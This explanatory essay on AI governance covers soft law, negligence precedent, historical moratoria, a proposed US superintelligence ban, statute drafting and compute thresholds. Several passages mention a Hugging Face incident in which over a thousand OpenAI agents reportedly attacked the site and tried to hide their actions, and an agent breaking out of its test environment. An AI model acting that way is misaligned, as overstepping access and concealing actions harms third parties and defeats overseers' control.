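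A company can fail to follow even a written commitment. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety information only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

### How soft law becomes binding

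Soft law can gain legal force unchanged, most simply when a statute refers to it. A private group in the United States published the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and most states and many cities have since made some edition of it law. Under a Texas AI statute in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI, or with a similar recognised framework.

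The words "latest version" keep the Texas law current, but they also let a federal agency change the effect of a state statute without a vote by Texas legislators. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework.

European law gives standards force through a presumption of conformity. The legislature sets a general requirement, such as adequate security, and private standards bodies work out the technical details. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement. It may use another method, but must then prove that the method meets the requirement. In 2016 the EU's highest court held that such standards are part of EU law. A company that follows the AI Code gets a somewhat weaker benefit. It may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a formal standard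 exists. A formal standard could take a while, since the European bodies preparing standards for other parts of the Act missed their first deadline, in April 2025.

A regulator can also treat a broken promise as deception. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Snapchat of misleading users by saying their messages would disappear, when recipients could easily save them. Snapchat had no legal duty to offer disappearing messages, but once it advertised them, it had to describe them truthfully. The company settled and accepted twenty years of outside privacy monitoring. The FTC could take the same approach to a developer that falsely claims to test every model for dangerous abilities.

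This route encourages companies to be vague, because a regulator could prove little false in a promise only to "prioritise safety". It also depends on the regulator's willingness to act. Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

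Customers and funders can make a code binding by writing it into a contract. The US guidelines on recombinant DNA had force partly because laboratories that ignored them could lose their federal grants. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of leading scientific journals that publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) makes a similar case for buyers of AI. Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds insurers, who can refuse to cover a company that ignores good practice. This kind of pressure depends on the enforcer having something the company needs. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can insist on a standard, but a small business that rents access to a frontier model usually has to accept the developer's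 terms.

### Industry custom as evidence of reasonable care

Courts can also use soft law as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The leading American case on how much weight such evidence deserves is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat case which held that a company can be negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice.

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. These two tugs had no working receivers. Their owners could say that most tug companies did not supply receivers either.

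In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tug owners liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he refused to make it the legal test because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Radios were cheap and could save a crew, so courts could require them even if hardly any tug owners had bought them.

The ruling means that an AI developer cannot escape a negligence claim just by showing that it did what its competitors do or followed a code they all signed. If the whole industry tests agents on systems connected to the internet without adequate barriers, a court may find the whole industry careless. Following a good standard still helps a developer's defense, and ignoring one weakens it. The White House accord might therefore matter most in lawsuits its signatories did not have in mind. A developer without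 an external auditor would have to explain why it lacked a precaution that six leading companies had publicly accepted.

Anyone could see what a radio cost and what it would have done that night in Hand's case, but a judge in an AI case may find it much harder to tell whether another month of testing would have revealed that an agent would break out of its test environment. Internal records may be more useful here than industry codes, because a company whose own experts recommended a precaution can hardly argue that nobody in the field had thought of it. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball cites a New York Times report that staff had raised security concerns months earlier.

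### Does soft law delay legislation or prepare it?

Critics say that voluntary commitments make companies look regulated, which reduces the pressure on legislatures to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that companies can quietly go back on such promises when they get in the way of growth, and wants Congress to impose a duty of care. There is some evidence for these criticisms. OpenAI, Google and Meta made pledges at the Seoul summit, but within about three months all three were opposing California's S.B. 1047, which would have made safety plans compulsory. Companies can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, and OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, but none of the three treated its pledge as a first step towards that law.

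Defenders reply that soft law shows legislators what is workable, and the Seoul frameworks support this view. The EU Code requires a similar document, and a 2025 California statute obliges large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Legislators could require this because companies had already shown that they could write one. Marchant takes a more modest position than either side, calling soft law a "second-best approach" that will mostly fill the gap because binding rules are slow to arrive.

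International evidence suggests that soft law does not automatically become binding. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules that apply to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Many of these countries have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of them can act on what they find. Some of the voluntary provisions are very recent, so the binding share could rise.

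Soft law seems to prepare legislation where a legislature already wants to act, as in Brussels and Sacramento. It can give lawmakers tested text, but it can't create the majority needed to pass it. In Washington, by contrast, the companies' 2023 commitments have so far led only to Biden's executive order and then to a reporting rule that never took effect. The 2026 accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

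Preparatory work can also go out of date while lawmakers wait. In December 2024 a House task force published a long report on AI policy, with principles and recommendations on which Congress could have based a statute. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the report's proposals.

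## Moratoria: suspending an activity until rules exist

The House task force's proposals went out of date because AI developers kept working while Congress waited. A moratorium would suspend that work until rules exist. Governments and scientists have tried moratoria on genetic engineering, research on dangerous viruses, whaling and nuclear tests, with widely varying results.

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from biomedical science, to learn whether a moratorium would help with climate engineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate). They found that no earlier study had drawn on more than two cases. Their sample includes only moratoria that took effect, so it is a better guide to how moratoria work than to how hard they are to obtain.

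Herzog and Parson place a moratorium halfway between consent and prohibition, because the activity may later resume freely, resume under controls or become illegal. Whoever designs one must decide which activities it covers, whom it binds and whether a date, an outside event or a vote will end it. The design must also allow the work needed to decide the activity's future, such as safety studies or negotiations. They think this work largely determines the outcome, since the suspension only provides time.

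### Risk, principle and bargaining

Herzog and Parson sort the moratoria they study by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a poorly understood danger and find ways to control it. It has to stop the risky activity while still allowing research into how dangerous it is. People who carry out the activity sometimes support such a moratorium, either because they share the worry or because they expect outsiders to impose something harsher otherwise.

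A principled-conflict moratorium arises when opponents think an activity is wrong whatever its consequences. They would prefer a ban but lack the votes to pass it, so they accept a suspension. New evidence about risk rarely changes their minds. The clearest example in the study is the long American dispute over federal funding for research on human embryos and fetuses.

Bargaining moratoria stop each side from taking tempting actions that would wreck a negotiation. For example, nuclear powers have suspended weapons tests while discussing a treaty. In 2016 Herzog and Parson noted that every nuclear state except North Korea was still observing a test moratorium, although the treaty banning tests had never come into force.

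### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 scientists published the first successful experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Other biologists worried that an altered organism might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a committee of about a dozen eminent scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone the two kinds of experiment it considered most dangerous. Some researchers thought the committee was exaggerating, but all of them complied.

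The committee had asked for the delay so that an international meeting could consider the risks. Scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with safety measures, many of which laboratories already used for highly infectious germs. They ended the moratorium after seven months, over strong objections from a minority, but kept two kinds of experiment on hold.

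The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began writing guidelines straight after Asilomar and published them in 1976. Its director insisted on public hearings, even though many scientists were sceptical of them. NIH chose guidelines over binding regulations so that it could act before support for the voluntary rules faded and could revise the guidelines easily. The guidelines formally covered only NIH-funded research, but every other federal research agency adopted them, as did most private biotechnology companies, which hoped to avoid the stricter bills then before Congress.

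NIH started revising the guidelines within months, as evidence grew that its advisers had overestimated the risks. Herzog and Parson report that millions of experiments since then have caused no hazardous incident. This record suggests the danger was smaller than feared, so it cannot prove that the moratorium prevented an accident. The guidelines covered accidents but not deliberate misuse.

### Gain-of-function research on viruses

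Influenza researchers tried to repeat this success forty years later. In 2011, teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Work that gives a virus new abilities is called gain-of-function research. The teams said their research would help the world prepare for a pandemic, but critics feared it could start one.

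In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers suspended the work for sixty days, and in March they extended the suspension indefinitely. One of their stated aims was to explain "the public health benefits of this work". They resumed about a year later in countries that had approved guidelines. By then the United States still had no specific safety rules for the research, and nobody had completed the risk assessment NIH had asked for. One critic wrote in *Nature* that many of the scientists had used the time for "self-justification".

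Several safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 revived the controversy. That October the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS until it had a new policy. Officials expected this to take about a year, but the government did not lift the pause until December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The review did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension.

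### Modified crops and whales

Under a 1990 European directive, a company needed EU approval to sell a genetically modified crop, and a member state could still block the crop on its own territory. In June 1999 twelve member states said they would suspend new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing. Twelve states were enough to prevent any approval. The EU adopted those rules in 2001 and 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004.

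This moratorium formally achieved what its supporters wanted, but the rules did not end the conflict. Nine states were still blocking cultivation about ten years later. Many opponents distrusted agricultural companies, or the experts who kept finding the crops safe, and better risk assessment did not resolve that distrust. The EU also denied that a moratorium had ever existed, so nobody designed a process for ending it. Herzog and Parson suggest that the delay may have helped simply by exhausting both sides. In 2015 the EU let each member state ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, which settled who could decide but not whether the crops were dangerous.

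Commercial whaling has the longest-running moratorium of the four. In 1946 fifteen whaling nations created the International Whaling Commission to set catch limits based on scientific advice. The commission ignored that advice through the 1960s and allowed far too much hunting. Countries opposed to whaling then joined, and in 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero. The decision took effect in 1986, and the members were to reconsider it after a scientific report due in 1990.

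The report concluded that hunters could safely take whales from some stocks. Opponents of whaling refused to lift the moratorium until the commission had procedures to ensure that hunters obeyed catch limits, and the chairman of the Scientific Committee resigned in protest. Opponents have blocked attempts to lift the moratorium ever since. Norway, which had used its right to object to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan killed thousands of whales under an exception for research, then left the commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters.

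### Why some moratoria lead to rules

The recombinant DNA moratorium produced rules because scientists could investigate what they disagreed about. They already knew how to contain dangerous organisms, and they could improve those methods without doing the suspended experiments. Research can address only part of the dispute over whaling. Biologists can estimate how many whales a stock can lose, but they cannot show an opponent of whaling that killing whales is acceptable.

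Even when a moratorium is meant to settle an answerable question, outsiders need to trust the people answering it. Scientists dominated both the DNA moratorium and the first virus moratorium. The DNA researchers accepted rules that turned out to be stricter than necessary, and the public could watch NIH relax them later, whereas the influenza researchers mostly treated public fear as the problem. They lost control of the decision when accidents at federal laboratories seemed to justify that fear.

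Voting rules can also leave a review clause with little force, if they let supporters of a suspension keep it in place by doing nothing. The whaling commission needs a three-quarters majority to change a catch limit. Opponents of whaling barely cleared this in 1982, with 78% of the votes cast. The same rule then protected the suspension, because nine of the same 32 countries could have blocked a vote to restore the limits.

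A moratorium that leaves a dispute unresolved can still succeed, depending on its aim. The whaling moratorium never led to the managed hunting anticipated in its text, but catches fell far below their earlier levels, which is what many of its supporters wanted.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than a thousand people signed at first, including well-known technology leaders, and many thousands more signed later.

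The plan resembled the DNA moratorium. It covered only the most advanced work, and the signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. But no major developer paused and no government intervened. The scientists who called for a delay in 1974 were asking colleagues in their own field, many of whom depended on public grants, while the 2023 signatories were asking rival companies to give up a commercial lead and had nothing to withhold from a company that refused. The letter also gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4".

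### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. When Sanders announced it earlier that month, he cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their actions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in Britain also seeks a ban.

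The American bill combines a moratorium with two prohibitions. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also included systems that only match human performance. Even under the bill's narrower wording, a court would have to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the system with.

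The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these traits include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The moratorium would cover advanced AI, which the sponsors define by a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the level in Biden's 2023 order. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the moratorium would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit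 its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly.

Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent, which is an obstacle under the hacking statute in cases like the July incidents.

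Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw models people already use. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of its listed traits. One trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. A company therefore could not lawfully keep its current model on its servers.

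This criticism seems right about the wording it quotes. In 1974 scientists merely postponed experiments they had not yet done, whereas a rule that takes away a product millions of people use would be far more disruptive and meet far more opposition. Casar told an interviewer in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Such a bill would still have to define that term. According to Reason, the September bill uses it once without defining it.

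The bill has supporters inside the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' worries, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

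### What work could continue

Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. Smaller models could continue to serve hospitals and schools, provided they had none of the listed traits. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* objects that a halt would delay benefits in medicine, education and legal services. Allowing smaller models partly answers that objection, but the benefits that only a more capable model could bring would still be delayed.

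Safety research is a harder problem. Biologists could improve their containment methods without doing the suspended experiments, but developers learn much of what they know about a model's dangerous abilities by testing that model. Herzog and Parson describe the same difficulty in climate engineering, where small trials reveal only some of the effects of a large one. They discuss an earlier proposal, which Parson co-wrote, to set two thresholds. The moratorium would cover everything above the higher threshold, researchers could work freely below the lower one, and rules for activity between the two would come later as knowledge grew.

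An AI law could borrow this idea, for example by letting approved laboratories study powerful models under guard but not sell access to them. The Sanders and Casar summary points in this direction, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from models, and whoever removes them has to hold the model and understand it fairly well.

### Whether anyone could verify a pause

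Brookings argued in 2023 that violations of a moratorium would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless an employee reported them. Data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to get and have few uses.

The comparison is fair for small models but much weaker for the largest ones. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training would need about 800 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take about a month. Clusters of that size draw a great deal of power, and the chips come from very few suppliers, so a government could find most of them. But 1,000 chips would reach the threshold in less than ten months, and many organisations can afford that many. A higher threshold would be easier to police but would miss more models. Any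 threshold would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

Inspectors would have to test a company's internal model themselves, or rely on the company's tests, to learn whether it can deceive people or speed up AI research. They could not detect these precursor traits by counting chips. Whistleblowers might help more than Brookings expected, given how many employees at AI companies publicly support the bill.

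Construction is much easier to check, because an inspector can see a building site from the road. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the building of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. But companies could still train models in the data centres they already have.

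### The number of developers and foreign competition

A moratorium is easier to maintain when it applies to few parties. The Commerce Department expected its unfinished reporting rule, which had a higher threshold, to cover no more than fifteen companies. That is a manageable number to inspect, but a single violator can undo the restraint of all the others.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many promising technologies that governments or inventors delayed or abandoned. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb. People in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks we underestimate how often restraint works, because weapons that were never built leave little historical record.

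He does not conclude that restraint would be easy with AI. Restraint came more easily where a project promised nothing useful for years, where one institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. By contrast, AI companies earn money from each new model, and several compete. Public dislike of AI has probably grown since he wrote, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

The most common objection to a moratorium is that foreign rivals would keep working. An American law would not bind companies in China, and Brookings warned that they would gain the knowledge and jobs that American companies gave up. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, a short pause would carry less risk of falling behind than it would in a close race, but an indefinite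 pause would eventually erase any lead.

Sanders wants Trump to agree on limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, and the bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek a worldwide ban. Some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. A mutual pause would be a bargaining moratorium, which works only if it is reasonably even-handed and each side can see that the other is complying. Both governments must also want a deal, and in the same speech Trump repeated his opposition to any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The United States could pause without an agreement, but supporters would have to defend the pause again each time a Chinese company released a better model.

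### What would end a pause

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has no end date and could last for years, because Congress would first have to fund the new department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and the department would have to hire staff and write rules. Any group that wanted the pause to continue could hold up the funding or the appointments, much as opponents of whaling have withheld their votes.

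In 1974 Congress suspended federal funding for research on embryos for four months while a commission gave advice. The government lifted the suspension in 1975, but the new rules required an ethics board to review each proposal. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so the research still received no federal money, although no law prohibited it. In 1985 Congress turned this unintended lapse into a formal prohibition, which lasted until 1993.

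Setting an end date for a moratorium creates different problems. Brookings predicted that a six-month moratorium would lead to a dispute over whether to extend it, leaving companies unable to plan. In 1994, World Trade Organization members adopted a five-year moratorium on one kind of intellectual property complaint. They were still extending it in 2015, with little discussion of the underlying question. Developers might also wait for the moratorium to end without helping to write the rules.

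A better design might combine the two. The pause would expire on a fixed date unless Congress voted to extend it, and companies could resume earlier if they met interim safety rules. Developers would then have a reason to help write those rules, and nobody could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. But the interim rules would have to be ready early. The DNA researchers managed this in seven months, largely because they could adapt precautions that laboratories already used. AI developers' own safety frameworks are a weaker starting point, because most do not define when a company must stop.

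### Suspending regulation

Some American politicians have proposed suspending regulation of AI while the technology develops. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. Supporters argued that dozens of conflicting state laws would burden small companies most and slow the country in its competition with China. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, replied that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws. A later version of the bill tied the freeze to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

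A freeze on regulation shifts the burden of delay from companies to the people the technology harms. Companies lose money every month that an activity is suspended, so they want the rules finished, but they can carry on when the rules themselves are suspended. The 2025 proposal did not require anybody to study the risks or write a federal law during the ten years. By Herzog and Parson's account, this is a serious flaw, because the work done during a suspension largely decides its outcome. Ten years is also a very long time in this field. In 2015, ten years before the vote, no company sold a general-purpose language model.

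A moratorium can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress suspended new state taxes on internet access for three years, partly to protect a young industry. It extended the moratorium repeatedly and in 2016, after the industry had matured, made it permanent.

Supporters of a freeze on state AI laws kept trying after the Senate vote. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2025, would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Preemption is again in dispute in the federal bills of 2026.

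An executive order cannot by itself suspend a state law, which stays in force until a court blocks it or Congress preempts it. The order therefore works mainly by making regulation riskier and more expensive for states. At least some states have continued to regulate. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his own plan a few days later.

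## Writing a new statute

Whether Congress suspends AI development or state regulation of it, someone still has to write the rules that follow. Congress and the British Parliament have written statutes to fill gaps left by new technologies, with mixed results.

### Radio and the power to refuse

When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank, radio mostly carried telegraph messages between ships and the shore. The Act required anyone who transmitted to hold a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, but it gave the Secretary no express power to refuse an applicant. This hardly mattered until commercial broadcasting began in 1920. By the end of 1922 more than 500 stations were sharing a few frequencies.

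Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, tried to keep order by assigning each station a frequency and broadcasting hours. A federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that he could not refuse a licence. Zenith, a radio manufacturer with a Chicago station, was unhappy with its two hours a week and moved to a frequency that American officials had left to Canada. The government prosecuted it, but in April 1926 a federal judge ruled for Zenith because the 1912 Act did not let Hoover impose such limits.

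The acting Attorney General agreed with the judge in July, and Hoover gave up. Almost 200 new stations started broadcasting over the next seven months, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they liked. Many listeners could hear little but interference.

The Radio Act of February 1927 supplied the missing power by creating the Federal Radio Commission, which could refuse licences and assign frequencies according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". That phrase is vague, but it is still in the Communications Act nearly a century later. Congress was less sure about the commission itself and gave it most of its licensing power for only one year, then renewed the power repeatedly before making it indefinite in 1929.

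Some economists think Congress acted too soon. In November 1926 an Illinois court had protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer on a nearby frequency, relying partly on older property cases. Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that property rights of this kind could have divided up the airwaves without a commission. That might have worked, but radio signals cross state lines, and courts would have had to settle hundreds of disputes while the interference continued.

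### Online services and Section 230

In the early 1990s, two American trial courts had to decide who was liable for libels posted online. *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned a newsletter on CompuServe's service. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared, so the judge compared the company to a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or should know that it is selling a libel.

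*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) concerned an anonymous post on a Prodigy message board that accused a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy had content guidelines and used software to screen out offensive language. The judge held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, and publishers are liable for libel they print whether or not they knew of it. Each comparison was reasonable, but together they meant that a company could reduce its legal risk by not moderating anything.

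Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden responded to the Prodigy ruling by drafting Section 230 of the Communications Act, which became law in February 1996, nine months after the ruling. Its main clause bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Another clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

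The statute did more than reverse the Prodigy decision. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the statute protected AOL even after a victim had told the company about false posts. A bookshop given the same notice could have been liable. Congress has changed Section 230 little since then, apart from adding an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

Courts might have corrected the Prodigy decision without Congress. In 1999 New York's highest court, applying the common law, held that Prodigy was not the publisher of messages an impostor had sent in a teenager's name. But that ruling came four years after the original decision and applied in only one state. Section 230 gave the industry an answer sooner, but it also stopped judges from working out when a service that knows about a libel should have to remove it.

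Section 230 protects online services from liability for information from "another" provider, and it counts anyone who helps create the information as a provider. A chatbot developer will therefore find it hard to claim immunity for text that its own model generated. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the section, have both said they do not think it protects generative AI.

### Embryos made without fertilisation

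Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult cell. This method involves no fertilisation, so on a literal reading a human embryo made this way fell outside the Act, and a scientist would need no licence to create one or even to implant it in a woman. The Act banned one form of cloning, replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, but it did not ban replacing the nucleus of an egg.

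The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, asked the courts to confirm this gap, hoping to force Parliament to reconsider its permission for cloning research. A High Court judge accepted the literal reading on 15 November 2001. Nineteen days later, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act. The Act made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, but left laboratory research on such embryos unregulated.

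The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, closed the rest of the gap in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), when it held that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to leave them out, because in 1990 nobody thought they were possible. He read the words about fertilisation as fixing the moment when legal protection began. He explained that a statute about dogs could never apply to cats, but could apply to animals that people only later regarded as dogs.

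Bingham asked roughly what German lawyers ask to decide whether a gap is unplanned. His answer was bold for a statute with criminal penalties, and the American judges who refused to call an airplane a motor vehicle might have decided the case differently. Parliament relied on the ruling only until 2008, when it removed fertilisation from the basic definition and allowed ministers, subject to its approval, to extend the definition in response to developments in science or medicine.

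### Wording, updating and expiry

The embryo definition failed because its drafters described how scientists made embryos in 1990, though they were concerned with embryos made by any method. Drafters can avoid this with technology-neutral wording, which describes the conduct or the harm without naming the device. Such wording lasts longer, but it gives people less notice of what it covers and may come to cover too much, as the federal hacking statute did once most people used computers at work.

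A statute can name a specific technology and also cover similar ones. In 1988, after a newspaper obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental records, Congress protected the records of people who rent "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". Naming cassettes made clear what Congress had in mind, and the word "similar" later allowed courts to apply the law to streaming.

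A legislature can also let an agency update the statute. The British power to redefine "embryo" is narrow, because it covers a few words and Parliament can refuse its consent. A broader power can keep a statute current for longer, but it transfers more lawmaking to unelected officials. In the United States, the statute must also define the agency's power clearly, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of vague provisions.

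A sunset clause makes a law or part of it expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It suits a technology whose effects lawmakers cannot yet judge, if someone gathers evidence in the meantime. The early renewals of the radio commission gave Congress regular chances to reconsider, but a protection can also lapse because the legislature is busy or divided.

A federal legislature must also choose between a floor and a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, so they can respond if the federal rule proves too weak. A ceiling stops states from adding requirements, which gives companies one set of duties, but any mistake in the federal rule then applies everywhere until Congress corrects it.

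### What a compute threshold counts

Most AI statutes and drafts aimed at frontier models also use a compute threshold. Developers can estimate the computation used to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiplying the result by six. The six is there because, for each parameter and token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

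Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, is roughly this size. The total is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but 36% of the 10<sup>26</sup> used in California's law and the main federal drafts. To reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

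The formula leaves out any further training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier models introduced in July, does count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications.

A harder problem is that developers can get more ability from the same amount of computation each year. Suppose better methods halve every year the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Matching a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would then take only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years, far below the American threshold.

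The July version of the FRONTIER Act handles this badly. It directs officials to consider advances in efficiency and to set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, but it only allows them to raise the threshold, when greater efficiency would usually be a reason to lower it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that an agency could not extend the law to them. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can move the threshold in either direction and can also apply the stricter rules to an individual model that falls below it.

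The number of operations used to train a model does not measure what people do with the finished model. A model can often solve harder problems when given more computation while it works. A company can also run many copies together, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, and give them access to tools. Training a small model on a large model's answers can pass on some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. The FRONTIER Act addresses this kind of training only in an emergency, when an order blocking one model would also cover new models trained largely on its outputs.

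Some laws add a financial test, which spares universities and small companies. In the July bill, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory that spent billions but sold nothing would not count as large, however capable its model. It would still have to report serious incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

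### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a tool for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. General-purpose models, which have no single purpose, did not fit this scheme.

In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the member states' governments agreed on their version of the EU's AI Act, which included added provisions for general-purpose systems. The European Parliament added its own duties for the developers of such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules on the models, partly because they feared for European companies such as Mistral. Under the compromise that negotiators reached in December, all providers of general-purpose models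 must supply technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

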